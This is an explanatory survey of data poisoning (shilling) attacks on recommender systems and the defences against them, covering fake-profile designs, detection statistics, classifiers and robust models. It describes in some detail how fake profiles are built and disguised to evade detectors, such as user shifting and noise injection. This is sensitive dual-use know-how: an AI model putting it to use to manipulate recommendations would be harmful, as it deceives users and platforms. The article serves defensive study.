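# Defences against data poisoning attacks on recommender systems

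## What is a poisoning attack on a recommender system, and what can a defender do about it?

A recommender system picks out the few films, books or products in a large catalogue that a particular person will probably like. Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the recorded behaviour of many users and needs no information about the items themselves. Anyone who can open an account can add ratings or clicks to these records, so a publisher who wants a book recommended to more people can open fifty accounts and rate it highly from each.

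In a data poisoning attack, someone adds false data to a model's training data to change its output. Older names for this in the recommender systems field are shilling attack and profile injection. A push attack promotes an item, and a nuke attack demotes one. Some attackers may instead want to spoil every recommendation on a site. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) write that rival platforms are usually suspected of such attacks. Most of the research concerns push attacks, where the motive is clearest.

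O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) opened the subject with *Promoting Recommendations*. They pointed out that researchers had compared recommenders on many measures but not on robustness, the ability to predict well from noisy data, and argued that the noise to worry about was the kind malicious users added deliberately. In a longer analysis, *Collaborative recommendation*, O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues (2004) split robustness into accuracy (whether the recommendations are still good) and stability (whether they stay the same under attack). The other founding work is *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* by Lam and Riedl (2004), who ran a film recommender called MovieLens and had reason to wonder whether someone was manipulating it. They could point to Sony Pictures, which admitted in June 2001 that it had invented critics to praise its films, and to eBay, which was fighting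 sellers who bought good feedback.

### How a recommender turns ratings into predictions

The early attacks targeted nearest-neighbour methods. To predict how user $u$ will rate item $i$, the user-based version finds the $k$ users whose past ratings most resemble $u$'s and who have rated $i$, and averages their opinions of it:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v \in N} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_{v \in N} |w_{u,v}|}$$

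Here $N$ is the set of neighbours, $r_{v,i}$ is neighbour $v$'s rating of the item, $\bar r_v$ is their average rating, and $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity between the two users. The similarity is usually the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two people rate the same items above and below their own averages. Some people rate more generously than others, so the formula subtracts $\bar r_v$ to measure how far above their own average each neighbour rated the item.

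An item-based version turns the table on its side. It measures the similarity $s_{i,j}$ between items, from the pattern of ratings each has received, and predicts from the user's own ratings of the items most like $i$:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{j} s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j} |s_{i,j}|}$$

Item profiles are harder for an attacker to manipulate than user profiles. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) observed in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that an attacker can write a whole user profile from scratch but can only add entries to an item's profile, most of which comes from real users.

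Matrix factorisation drops the neighbours. It gives every user a short vector $p_u$ and every item a short vector $q_i$ (embeddings, typically of a few dozen numbers) and predicts a rating from their product:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = p_u^\top q_i$$

Training chooses the vectors that minimise the squared error on the known ratings, plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that keeps the vectors small:

$$\min_{p,q} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} (r_{u,i} - p_u^\top q_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|p_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|q_i\|^2\Big)$$

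The Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, showed this approach to be better than nearest neighbours, according to Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. It is still open to fake users, and the formula indicates where. If we hold the user vectors fixed, the best vector for item $i$ is

$$q_i = \Big(\sum_{u} p_u p_u^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_{u} r_{u,i}\, p_u$$

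with both sums running over the users who rated the item. Each fake user adds one term to each sum. If two thousand people have rated a film, twenty more terms hardly matter. If seven have, the fake users largely decide where the film sits.

All of this assumes star ratings, which are explicit feedback. Many services have only implicit feedback: purchases, clicks, viewing time. The trouble with such data, as Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, put it, is the lack of evidence about what people dislike. Someone who never clicked on a film may hate it or may never have heard of it. A common way round this is Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which predicts an order rather than a rating. BPR takes triples of a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user has interacted with and an item $j$ that the user has not, and trains the model to score $i$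 above $j$:

$$L = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat x_{u,i} - \hat x_{u,j}) + \lambda \|\Theta\|^2$$

The $\hat x$ are predicted scores (often $p_u^\top q_i$ again), $\Theta$ is the set of model parameters, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the clicked item scores well above the other one. A fake user who clicks on the target item therefore creates many training triples in which the target is the clicked item, and each triple pulls the target's vector towards the fake user's. If the fake user has also clicked on items that real users click on, the fake user's vector lies near theirs, so the target's vector moves towards real users' vectors too.

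### What goes into a fake profile

A fake profile is the set of ratings or clicks entered by one fake user, and it has four parts. The target item gets the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. Selected items are a few chosen for their connection to the audience the attacker wants to reach. Filler items make the profile resemble a genuine user's. All other items are left unrated. Nearly all the classic attacks differ only in how they handle the selected and filler items.

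| Push attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random ratings around the average of the whole system | One overall average |
| Average | None | Random ratings around each item's own average | The average of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few bestsellers, rated at the maximum | Random ratings, as in the random attack | Which items are bestsellers |
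| Segment | Items that a chosen audience loves, rated at the maximum | The minimum rating | What that audience loves |

Lam and Riedl introduced the random and average attacks. In the random attack, they drew fake users' ratings from a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1, which is roughly how MovieLens users rate films. The average attack requires more information because it uses each item's average rating, but many sites display this.

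The bandwagon attack needs less information about the ratings. A few blockbusters collect a large share of all ratings, so a fake user who rates them highly overlaps with almost everybody. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, gave the example of an author who ties her own book to *The Da Vinci Code*. They designed the segment attack for item-based recommenders. Its fake users give top marks to the target and to, say, five famous horror films, and bottom marks to the filler items. This makes the target's ratings correlate positively with those of the horror films and negatively with the rest, so the item-based formula recommends it to people who like horror, who are also the most likely to buy it and the least likely to find the suggestion odd.

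A small example shows how the user-based formula fails under attack. The genuine users and the first fake profile below come from the teaching slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*; the other two fake profiles are built the same way. The last column gives each user's correlation with Alice over Items 1 to 4.

| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Target | Correlation with Alice |
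|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| User 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.54 |
| User 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.68 |
| User 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.72 |
| User 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Fake 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.97 |
| Fake 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.97 |

Suppose the recommender uses up to three neighbours and, as is usual, ignores users whose ratings correlate negatively with Alice's. Before the attack, only User 2 qualifies. User 2 rated the target 2, which is 1 point below their average of 3, so the recommender subtracts 1 from Alice's average of 3.25 and predicts a rating of 2.25, too low for her to be shown the item. After the attack, the three fake users take all three places because they are more similar to Alice than User 2 is. They rated the target 1, 1.4 and 1 points above their averages, and adding the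 weighted mean of those differences to Alice's average raises her predicted rating to 4.39.

A larger neighbourhood helps little in this example. With four neighbours, User 2 is included again, but the prediction falls only to 3.97. Lam and Riedl checked this on real data after a colleague suggested that their neighbourhood of 20 was too small. They repeated some of their experiments with 500 neighbours, found very little difference, and noted that the larger neighbourhood was, if anything, easier to attack.

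### How much harm a few fake users can do

Two measures recur in nearly every experiment. Prediction shift is the average change in the target item's predicted rating. If $\hat r_{u,i}$ is the prediction before the attack, $\hat r'_{u,i}$ the prediction after it, and $U$ the set of test users, then

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} (\hat r'_{u,i} - \hat r_{u,i})$$

In the example, Alice's own term in this sum is +2.14. Hit ratio is the share of users whose top-$N$ list contains the target item:

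$$\mathrm{HitRatio}_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} H_{u,i}$$

where $H_{u,i}$ is 1 if item $i$ is among the $N$ items recommended to user $u$ and 0 otherwise. Hit ratio is closer to what an attacker cares about, because a film that climbs from 1.5 to 3 stars has a large prediction shift and still appears on nobody's list.

Lam and Riedl used about a million MovieLens ratings by 7,463 users on 3,404 films. They added between 25 and 100 fake users to push or nuke 22 target films at once. With 100 fake users (an attack size of 1.3%), the average attack raised the user-based predictions for the targets by 1.30 stars and the random attack by 0.83. Before the attack, a typical user's top 40 contained 0.57 target films. The average attack increased this by 1,918%, to between 11 and 12.

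The item-based recommender was much more resistant. The same average attack shifted its predictions by 0.47 stars, and the random attack shifted them by only 0.07. Even after the worst push attack, the average top 40 contained fewer than one target film. The two measures also ranked the attacks differently here. The random attack increased the targets' presence in the top 40 by 229%, compared with 117% for the average attack, so anyone who looked only at prediction shift would have picked the wrong attack as the more harmful.

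Each of these fake users rated every film in the catalogue, and Lam and Riedl admitted that an operator could spot them by the sheer number of their ratings. Mobasher and colleagues reported that the average attack works just as well against a user-based recommender when the fake users rate only a small subset of the items, which makes them less conspicuous. They used MovieLens 100K, a public set of 100,000 ratings by 943 users on 1,682 films that became the standard testing ground. In the slides, an average or bandwagon attack with an attack size of 3% has an effect of about 1.5 stars on a user-based recommender and 0.15 stars on an item-based one. That gap had raised some hope that item-based methods might be a defence in themselves, but the segment attack ended that hope. It needed less information than the average attack, yet it moved item-based predictions further among users who had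 given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*.

Attackers who know which formula the recommender uses can be far more effective. In one test on MovieLens 100K with an attack size of 2%, or about 19 fake users with 100 ratings each, the average attack put the target in the top ten for 3% of users, a "probe" attack for 34% and a "popular" attack for 65%. In the probe attack, the attacker starts with ten seed ratings, asks the recommender for recommendations, and copies the suggested items and predicted ratings into the fake profile. The popular attack rates well-known films, giving 2 stars to the better-liked ones and 1 star to the others. These profiles still resemble genuine users because the user-based formula measures similarity by correlation, which depends only on the pattern of ups and downs. Since their average rating is about 1.5,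 a 5 for the target counts as roughly 3.5 stars above average, compared with only 1.4 for a fake user whose fillers average 3.6.

An attack that works well for demoting an item (a nuke attack) can work poorly for promoting one (a push attack). The love/hate attack, one of the most effective nuke attacks against user-based recommenders, requires no knowledge of the system. The fake users give 5 stars to randomly chosen filler items and 1 star to the target. This shifted the target's predicted rating almost twice as much as the "average" attack did. When the ratings were reversed to push an item, the love/hate attack did worse than the "random" attack.

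O'Mahony and colleagues (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks can succeed even when the attacker knows little about the domain. The number of accounts needed may be more of an obstacle. Nineteen accounts are easy to open, but 2% of a service with ten million users is 200,000 accounts, and each may require an email address and a test to prove that the user is human. A target with few ratings probably needs fewer accounts. In Lam and Riedl's user-based experiments, the films with the fewest ratings rose the most places in people's lists. That is a concern for new releases, which have few ratings and a lot of money behind them. This evidence comes from simulations, however. A long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were pushing new films on the site, but Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of it and found none.

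### Removing fake users or withstanding them

Some precautions need no new algorithm. An operator can make accounts harder to create or, as Lam and Riedl suggested, seed new items with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers so that a few strangers cannot determine how those items are rated. The other defences are detection, which finds fake profiles so that they can be removed or given less weight, and robust training, which trains the recommender so that fake profiles do less harm even if nobody finds them. Wang and colleagues sort the whole defence literature into these two categories. The two are easy to combine, since an operator can filter the data and then train a robust model on what is left.

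Detection is appealing because a removed profile can do no further damage, but it is difficult because any set of ratings could come from an honest person. People have strange tastes, and a recommender exists partly to serve them. A user who adores one obscure film and dislikes everything famous is unusual, but a thousand more like that may appear tomorrow. A profile is fake because someone invented the user, along with other users, to change how a particular item is recommended, and the ratings don't show this. The three fake rows in Alice's table could belong to three real people who share her taste and love the target, in which case a prediction of 4.39 would be correct.

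A sudden surge of ratings is not necessarily an attack either. In 2008 many video game players rated *Spore* on Amazon to protest against its copy protection, which distorted the game's ratings for some time. They were presumably real customers with a real grievance, and most researchers would not count their protest as an attack.

So detectors work from probabilities, and they make mistakes in both directions. Recall is the share of fake profiles that the detector catches, and precision is the share of flagged profiles that are fake. Precision is harder to keep high because fake users are rare. If an attacker adds nine fake users to the 943 in MovieLens 100K, an attack size of about 1%, a detector that catches all nine and wrongly flags just 5% of the genuine users will flag 47 real people. About five in six of the accounts it removes will then belong to customers. Those customers get worse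 recommendations or none, and the recommender loses their data. The loss probably hurts people with minority tastes most, because their ratings look the most unusual and their few like-minded neighbours are the hardest to replace. The earliest detectors, which are built on rating statistics, are subject to this trade-off between recall and precision.

An operator may also not know that an attack has happened. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, no attack raised the recommender's average error by more than 0.023 stars, even when it filled people's recommendation lists with the target films. Burke and colleagues pointed out that even an operator who notices that an item's ratings look wrong may be unable to tell which profiles are responsible. The system then has to compensate for the bias without deleting any profiles.

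Robust training limits the influence of fake ratings without requiring the operator to identify fake users, so it doesn't exclude genuine users by mistake. Methods include cost functions that give less weight to extreme ratings, as well as adversarial training and certifiable training, which *Robust Recommender System* (2023) lists among the main families. Robust training also reduces accuracy. Collaborative filtering is supposed to change its recommendations when people add ratings, and a model that responds less to fake fans of a film will usually respond less to real ones too. In the extreme case, a recommender that showed everyone the same fixed list would be immune to fake users but useless. The loss of accuracy tends to be greatest for new films and new users, because when there are few ratings, each honest one is more informative and fake ones can do more damage.

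## Can fake users be recognised from their rating statistics?

The earliest detectors reduce each user's ratings to a few statistics and look for users whose statistics are unusual. This can work because, to serve the attacker's purpose, a fake user must rate the target at or near an extreme and also resemble many real people at once, which few real people do.

### Features that separate fake users from real ones

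Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir (2005), in *Preventing Shilling Attacks in Online Recommender Systems*, proposed two features that later detectors kept. The first is rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA). It measures how far a user's ratings lie from each item's average, and counts a disagreement for more when few people have rated the item:

$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i \in P_u} \frac{|r_{u,i} - \bar r_i|}{NR_i}$$

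Here $P_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ has rated, $N_u$ is its size, $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s average rating and $NR_i$ is its number of ratings. The weighting makes sense because attackers gain the most from items with few ratings. The numbers below are invented, and the averages and counts are from before the attack.

| Film | Average | Number of ratings | Genuine user's rating | Contribution | Fake user's rating | Contribution |
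|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 400 | 5 | 0.0020 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| B | 3.8 | 200 | 2 | 0.0090 | 4 | 0.0010 |
| C | 3.0 | 100 | 5 | 0.0200 | 3 | 0.0000 |
| D | 3.5 | 50 | 2 | 0.0300 | 4 | 0.0100 |
| Target | 2.0 | 5 | none | | 5 | 0.6000 |
| **RDMA** | | | | **0.015** | | **0.122** |

The fake user's ratings of the four known films are much closer to the average than the genuine user's. But the fake user's RDMA is eight times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the rating of the target film.

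This result is easy to upset. If the genuine user had seen the target and loved it, their RDMA would be 0.132, higher than the fake user's. If the fake user had rated another 50 popular films close to their averages, each would have added only about 0.001 to the sum, and the division by $N_u$ would have brought their RDMA down to 0.012. Fake users are also harder to detect in a large attack. Once twenty of them have given the target 5 stars, it has 25 ratings with an average of 4.4, and it adds only 0.024 to each fake user's sum, instead of 0.6. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, dealt with the dilution from extra ratings by adding a feature that leaves out the division by $N_u$. Another feature in that paper divides by the square of $NR_i$, which puts still more weight on rarely rated films.

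The other feature from Chirita and colleagues is the degree of similarity with top neighbours (DegSim), a user's average similarity to their $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{DegSim}_u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in N_k(u)} w_{u,v}$$

where $N_k(u)$ is the set of those neighbours and $w_{u,v}$ is the Pearson correlation. Fake users should score high because they resemble one another as well as the people they were built to influence. In the earlier example with Alice, taking $k = 2$ and correlating over all the items two users share, Fake 2 has a DegSim of 0.93 and the genuine User 2 has only 0.34. But Alice herself scores 0.97, since the attacker designed the fake users to match her.

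Whether fake users score high on DegSim depends on the attack. Williams found that when fake users rate a large part of the catalogue at random, they are less similar to most users than a genuine user is, because their ratings ignore which films are generally liked. Average-attack profiles with few ratings show the opposite pattern. Williams settled on two versions of DegSim, one averaged over 450 neighbours (about half the users in MovieLens 100K) and one over only two neighbours, with a discount for pairs who have few films in common.

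Profile length is a simpler clue, since hardly anyone rates most of a catalogue by hand. The usual feature compares a user's number of ratings $n_u$ with the average number $\bar n$:

$$\mathrm{LengthVar}_u = \frac{|n_u - \bar n|}{\sum_{v} (n_v - \bar n)^2}$$

Counting a user's ratings exposes a fake user who rates all 1,682 films. It is much less effective against one who rates 3% of them, about 50, because the average MovieLens user has rated 106.

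Filler variance looks for the average attack in particular, whose filler ratings lie suspiciously close to each film's average. The detector doesn't know which item is the target, so it tries each item $t$ to which the user gave the top rating and computes

$$\mathrm{MeanVar}(t,u) = \frac{\sum_{i \in P_u \setminus \{t\}} (r_{u,i} - \bar r_i)^2}{|P_u| - 1}$$

It keeps the $t$ that gives the smallest value. In the table, the filler variance is 0.08 for the fake user and 2.04 for the genuine user.

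Detecting segment attacks requires a different measure, the gap between target and filler ratings. The detector takes the average rating of the user's top-rated items, subtracts the average of everything else they rated, and compares the result with the typical gap on the site. A fake user in a segment attack has a gap of 4 (5 stars against 1), the largest possible. This measure would miss the fake user in the table, whose gap of 1.25 is smaller than the genuine user's 3.

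### From a fixed rule to a trained classifier

Chirita and colleagues combined their features into an estimated probability that a user is fake. The recommender multiplies that user's similarity to everyone else by one minus this probability, so suspicious users keep their accounts but have less influence. The method was tested under favourable conditions for a detector, with fake users who rated every film and promoted three films at once, each with few and low ratings. When Williams reran the method against profiles with 3% filler, it still cut the prediction shift from small average attacks by half or more, but it did less well against random attacks.

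A fixed rule handles features like DegSim poorly, because a high value can suggest either a fake user or a real one. Burke, Mobasher, Williams and colleagues found that general features alone could not distinguish fake users from eccentric real ones, especially when profiles were short. They added features designed for each known attack, such as filler variance, and trained a supervised classifier to combine all the features. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), by Mobasher and colleagues, presents this approach as a consequence of describing the attacks formally, since anyone who knows how an attack generates its profiles also knows what they should look like.

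To get labelled examples for a supervised classifier, Williams took half of MovieLens 100K, assumed that all its users were genuine, and added fake users from 19 combinations of attack type and filler size. The classifier received 15 features for each user instead of the raw ratings, because learning from 1,682 mostly empty columns would have required an unrealistic number of examples. Williams tested it on the other half of the data, with new fake users added, and kept the test fair by making the segment attacks favour Harrison Ford films in training and horror films in the test. But the fake users in both halves were generated by the same methods. Companies have been reluctant to disclose the attacks they find, so outsiders don't know how closely real attackers follow these methods.

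The group compared three classifiers:

- k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which gives a user the label most common among the nine training users with the most similar features.
- C4.5, which builds a decision tree of yes-or-no tests on the features.
- A support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin.

Against average attacks with an attack size of 1%, C4.5 and the SVM had nearly perfect recall, but both wrongly flagged more genuine users than kNN did. The SVM had the best balance overall. With the SVM in place, attacks smaller than 10% produced no prediction shift, and the recommender's average error rose by less than 0.05 on the five-point scale.

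The detailed results in Williams's study help to explain these good numbers. Profile length was the most informative single feature against random, average and bandwagon attacks, but that ranking averages over filler sizes from 3% to 100%, several of which no real person would reach. The classifier missed more of the average and segment attackers when profiles were short. It caught very few segment attackers at an attack size of 0.5%, but more as the attack grew, because it could then detect that many suspicious profiles shared a target. Average, random and bandwagon attacks became harder to catch as they grew, probably because a pattern is no longer unusual when enough users show it.

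### Detection with few labels or none

An operator who has confirmed thirty fake accounts and suspects many more would have to simulate the rest to train a classifier of this kind. HySAD, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2012, is a semi-supervised detector for that situation. It selects the most useful features and fits a naive Bayes model, which estimates how likely each feature value is among fake and genuine users and multiplies these likelihoods together. HySAD first fits the model to the few labelled users, then estimates the probability that each unlabelled user is fake and refits the model with those estimates included. This lets the model also learn from the unlabelled users how people ordinarily behave on the site. HySAD can also handle a mixture of random and average attacks, whereas earlier work had usually tested one attack at a time. If the thirty confirmed accounts are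 all of one type, though, the model starts with little information about the others.

UnRAP, by Bryan, O'Mahony and Cunningham (2008), needs no labels. It gives each user an $H_v$ score, a measure that biologists had used to find groups of genes with similar activity:

$$H_v(u) = \frac{\sum_{i} (d_{u,i} - b_i)^2}{\sum_{i} d_{u,i}^2}$$

Here $d_{u,i} = r_{u,i} - \bar r_u$ is how far the user's rating of a film lies above their own average, and $b_i = \bar r_i - \bar r$ is how far the film's average lies above that of the whole system. The numerator is the variation that remains after allowing for how generous the user is and how well liked each film is, and the denominator is the user's total variation. Users whose ratings roughly follow general opinion score below 1, while those who choose ratings without regard to the film tend to score above 1.

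A high score alone is weak evidence that a user is fake, so UnRAP uses the scores to find the target item. It sorts users by score, takes the top ten, and picks the item on which their ratings deviate most from the average. Then it moves a window of ten users down the list, one user at a time, and sums the deviations on that item within the window at each step. It stops when the sum reaches zero, which suggests that the users in the window no longer share an interest in the item. Every user the window has passed becomes a suspect, except those who never rated the item or whose rating deviates in the opposite direction. UnRAP worked well on medium-sized attacks and outperformed other methods on them.

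Searching for a shared target is an advance over judging users one at a time. One profile that looks like an average attack may be a coincidence, as Williams pointed out, but a thousand such profiles favouring the same item probably are not. *Shilling Attack Detection* also looks for a group, but by examining the filler ratings. Detectors based on principal component analysis (PCA) look for a set of users whose ratings vary together.

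### The cost of flagging genuine users

O'Mahony and colleagues tried a detector that runs each time the recommender predicts a rating. To predict Alice's rating for a film, for example, the recommender gathers the neighbours whose ratings will determine the prediction. The detector splits these neighbours into two clusters and compares their average ratings for the film. If the averages are far apart, it flags an attack and discards the cluster whose ratings vary less, since fake users all give the target film much the same rating. The method came from online marketplaces, where it protected sellers' reputations from dishonest reviews.

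The filter kept out most of the fake users in a test with a nuke attack. When the attack was small, however, a significant share of the discarded users were genuine, and when there was no attack, the filter raised the recommender's average error by about 10%. This could happen because the filter can mistake ordinary disagreement about a film for an attack, and such disagreement is far more common than attacks. For example, ten genuine neighbours might fall into two clusters, one with ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 and the other with 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The averages are 4.8 and 2.4, and the first cluster varies less, so the filter discards the users who liked the film.

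Every detector has this problem, as the earlier example with nine fake users showed, and a short formula gives its size. Let $a$ be the attack size as a fraction of genuine users, $R$ the recall, and $S$ the specificity, which is the share of genuine users that the detector correctly leaves alone. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{aR}{aR + (1 - S)}$$

Williams's classifier had a specificity of just over 97% on data without an attack. With 97% specificity, perfect recall and an attack size of 1%, precision is 25%, so three out of four flagged users are genuine. With an attack size of 0.1%, precision is about 3%. For nine out of ten flagged users to be fake in a 1% attack, the detector could wrongly flag only one genuine user in 900. On a site with ten million users and no attack, 97% specificity means that 300,000 genuine users are flagged.

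How much this matters depends on what the operator does with the flagged users. Williams removed the flagged 3% from MovieLens and found that the recommender's average error rose from 0.7742 to 0.7772, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neighbourhood filtering reduces accuracy much more, perhaps because it can remove half the relevant opinions from any prediction, whereas the classifier removes only a few users in total. The result is good evidence that a site can lose 3% of its data with little effect on overall accuracy, but weaker evidence about people with minority tastes, because an average over all users may hide their losses. Chirita and colleagues reduce users' influence in proportion to suspicion, which seems better suited to such doubtful cases, but Williams got the best protection from complete removal.

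### Attacks that depart from the known patterns

A supervised detector recognises the patterns in its training data, but an attacker can use different ones. The argument for supervised detection is that the known attacks, which researchers derived from the recommender's formula, are the efficient ones. An attacker who departs from them should need more fake users for the same effect, and a larger attack is easier to notice in other ways. Williams tested this argument by disguising average and random attacks at an attack size of 1%.

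One disguise, noise injection, adds a small random number to every filler rating so that the ratings match the films' averages less closely. Another, user shifting, raises or lowers all of a fake user's filler ratings by the same random amount, which differs for each fake user. When profiles were short, both disguises reduced the detector's recall by more than 37% for the average push attack, more than 30% for the average nuke attack and more than 50% for the random nuke attack. Target shifting, which gives the target 4 stars instead of 5, had little effect on detection by itself. Williams thought it might work better for segment attacks, where detection depends more on the gap between the target's rating and the filler ratings, but left that for later work.

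On a recommender without a detector, the noisy and shifted attacks moved predictions nearly as far as the originals, which undermines the argument that disguising an attack must greatly weaken it. User shifting keeps its effect because Pearson correlation ignores a constant added to all of someone's ratings. The shifted fake user is exactly as similar to Alice as before, but every feature that measures distance from the films' averages changes. The Average-over-Popular attack removes another clue by choosing its fillers from among the most popular films.

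Changing the recommender helped more than a better detector might have. When two users have rated fewer than 50 films in common, some nearest-neighbour systems multiply their similarity by $n/50$, where $n$ is the number of shared films, because a correlation over three or four films is unreliable. A fake user who rates 50 films at random shares about three with an average MovieLens user, so their similarity shrinks to roughly 6% of its original value. With both the discount and the classifier, the largest prediction shift from any attack in the study was 0.06 stars, compared with 0.86 for the basic formula. Attackers can respond by rating more films or more popular ones, and Williams expected attacks built on popular items to get through more easily.

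Operators can also monitor items instead of users, which requires no assumption about what a fake profile looks like. Williams and colleagues used control charts, a manufacturing tool that raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard errors from its usual average. They applied the charts to films' average ratings, and in a related test they compared each film's ratings over three-day intervals with its earlier history. An alarm only marks an item as suspicious and does not remove any users, so a false alarm does less damage. But the charts missed many small push attacks on films that people already liked, because their averages had little room to rise, and they can't distinguish an attack from a burst of genuine enthusiasm.

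Later detectors use many of the same statistics. *An Obfuscated Attack Detection Approach for Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Kapoor, Gupta and Kumar, 2018) focuses on disguised profiles. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) still uses rating deviations and user characteristics, but looks for shifts in the model's item vectors, because fake ratings must move the target item's vector to change anyone's recommendations. Its detector needs no labelled examples. By 2025 researchers were also using the similarity between users, from which DegSim is calculated, to build graphs for neural networks that detect fake users.

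Hand-designed features still take little computation, and an operator can explain to a customer why a feature triggered an alarm. They depend on fake users being statistically different from real ones, an assumption that has become less reliable. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks from the preceding seven years in which the attacker trains a model to generate profiles that imitate real users' behaviour.

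## Can the recommendation model be made to ignore fake ratings?

A fake user who gets past a detector has as much influence on a nearest-neighbour recommender as any real user. Around 2006, researchers found that some other recommenders were harder to manipulate, even without a detector, because they reduce the ratings to a summary before making predictions. Researchers then worked on designing the summary so that fake ratings contributed little or nothing to it.

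### Recommenders that summarise their users

Mobasher, Burke and Sandvig (2006) tested a recommender that sorts users into segments. The k-means algorithm puts each user in the segment whose average ratings are closest to their own, recomputes the averages, and repeats until the segments stop changing. To predict Alice's rating for a film, the recommender finds the segments whose average ratings most resemble hers and combines their averages for the film, instead of using the ratings of individual neighbours.

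Suppose there are 30 segments, one genuine user in each has given a film 2 stars, and an attacker adds 60 fake users who give it 5. In a nearest-neighbour recommender that uses 20 neighbours, all 20 could be fake. K-means tends to put the fake users in the same segment because they resemble one another. If all 60 land in one segment, its average for the film rises to 4.95, but the other 29 segments stay at 2. Alice's prediction changes only if that segment is among her nearest, and even then it is only one of several segments that contribute to the prediction.

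A second version used probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA), which lets a user belong to several segments at once. It assumes that a hidden factor $z$, such as a taste for horror, lies behind each rating, and models the probability of seeing user $u$ together with item $i$ as

$$\Pr(u,i) = \sum_{z} \Pr(z)\,\Pr(u \mid z)\,\Pr(i \mid z)$$

Training finds the probabilities that make the recorded data most likely. Users with a high $\Pr(u \mid z)$ then form the segment for factor $z$.

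Average attacks shifted the predictions of the k-means and PLSA versions much less than those of the nearest-neighbour recommender. Both versions were slightly less accurate. With 30 segments, the mean absolute error was 0.76 stars for k-means and 0.75 for PLSA, compared with 0.74 for nearest neighbours.

Sandvig, Mobasher and Burke (2007) went further with association rules, which summarise the data as statements like "people who like *Alien* and *Jaws* also like *Psycho*". The support of a set of items is the share of users who like all of them. The confidence of a rule $X \Rightarrow Y$ is the share of those who like $X$ who also like $Y$:

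$$\mathrm{conf}(X \Rightarrow Y) = \frac{\mathrm{supp}(X \cup Y)}{\mathrm{supp}(X)}$$

The recommender keeps only item sets with enough support, and recommends the items that follow from a user's tastes with the highest confidence. Against average attacks with an attack size below 15%, it recommended an attacked item to only 0.1% of users, compared with 80% to 100% for the nearest-neighbour recommender.

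The support requirement explains most of this. If an attacker added 47 fake users to the 943 genuine users in MovieLens 100K, and each rated the target and a random 5% of the other films, only two or three of them would rate any particular filler film. No pair of target and filler film would therefore come near the required support.

The same reasoning explains why a segment attack defeats the method. All 47 fake users now give top marks to the same five horror films. If 30 genuine users also like all five, the rule leading from those films to the target has a confidence of 47/77, or 61%. Association rules also cover less of the catalogue than nearest neighbours do. A film that too few people like never appears in a rule, so the system never recommends it.

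Matrix factorisation also summarises users, and its accuracy soon made it the most important case. *Analysis of a low-dimensional linear model under recommendation attacks* (2006) reports that a recommender based on singular value decomposition (SVD), the classical way to factorise a table, was much more resistant to random and average attacks than nearest-neighbour methods. The update formula for $q_i$ may explain this, since it multiplies a fake user's rating by that user's vector $p_u$ before adding it to the sum. Random fillers follow none of the patterns that the factors describe, so once the model has subtracted average ratings, the penalty keeps $p_u$ short and the fake 5 has little effect. By this reasoning, average attacks should work better than random ones, because their fillers follow the general opinion of each film.

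There is some theory to support the finding. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* argues that nearest-neighbour methods can be highly susceptible while a class of linear models is relatively robust. *Stability of matrix factorization for collaborative filtering* (2012) distinguishes targeted attacks, where fake users follow genuine patterns except on a few items, from mass attacks, where they depart from them on many. It proves a small error for factorisation under targeted attacks, and a weaker result for mass attacks that holds only if the number of fake users $n_e$ satisfies

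$$n_e < \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\kappa^2 r}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{E}|Y_{i,j}|^2}{k^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of genuine users, $r$ the number of factors, $Y_{i,j}$ a true rating, and $k$ the largest possible rating, while $\kappa \ge 1$ measures how unequal the factors are in strength. For ten million users, ten factors of equal strength and ratings distributed as in MovieLens, this allows about 170 fake users.

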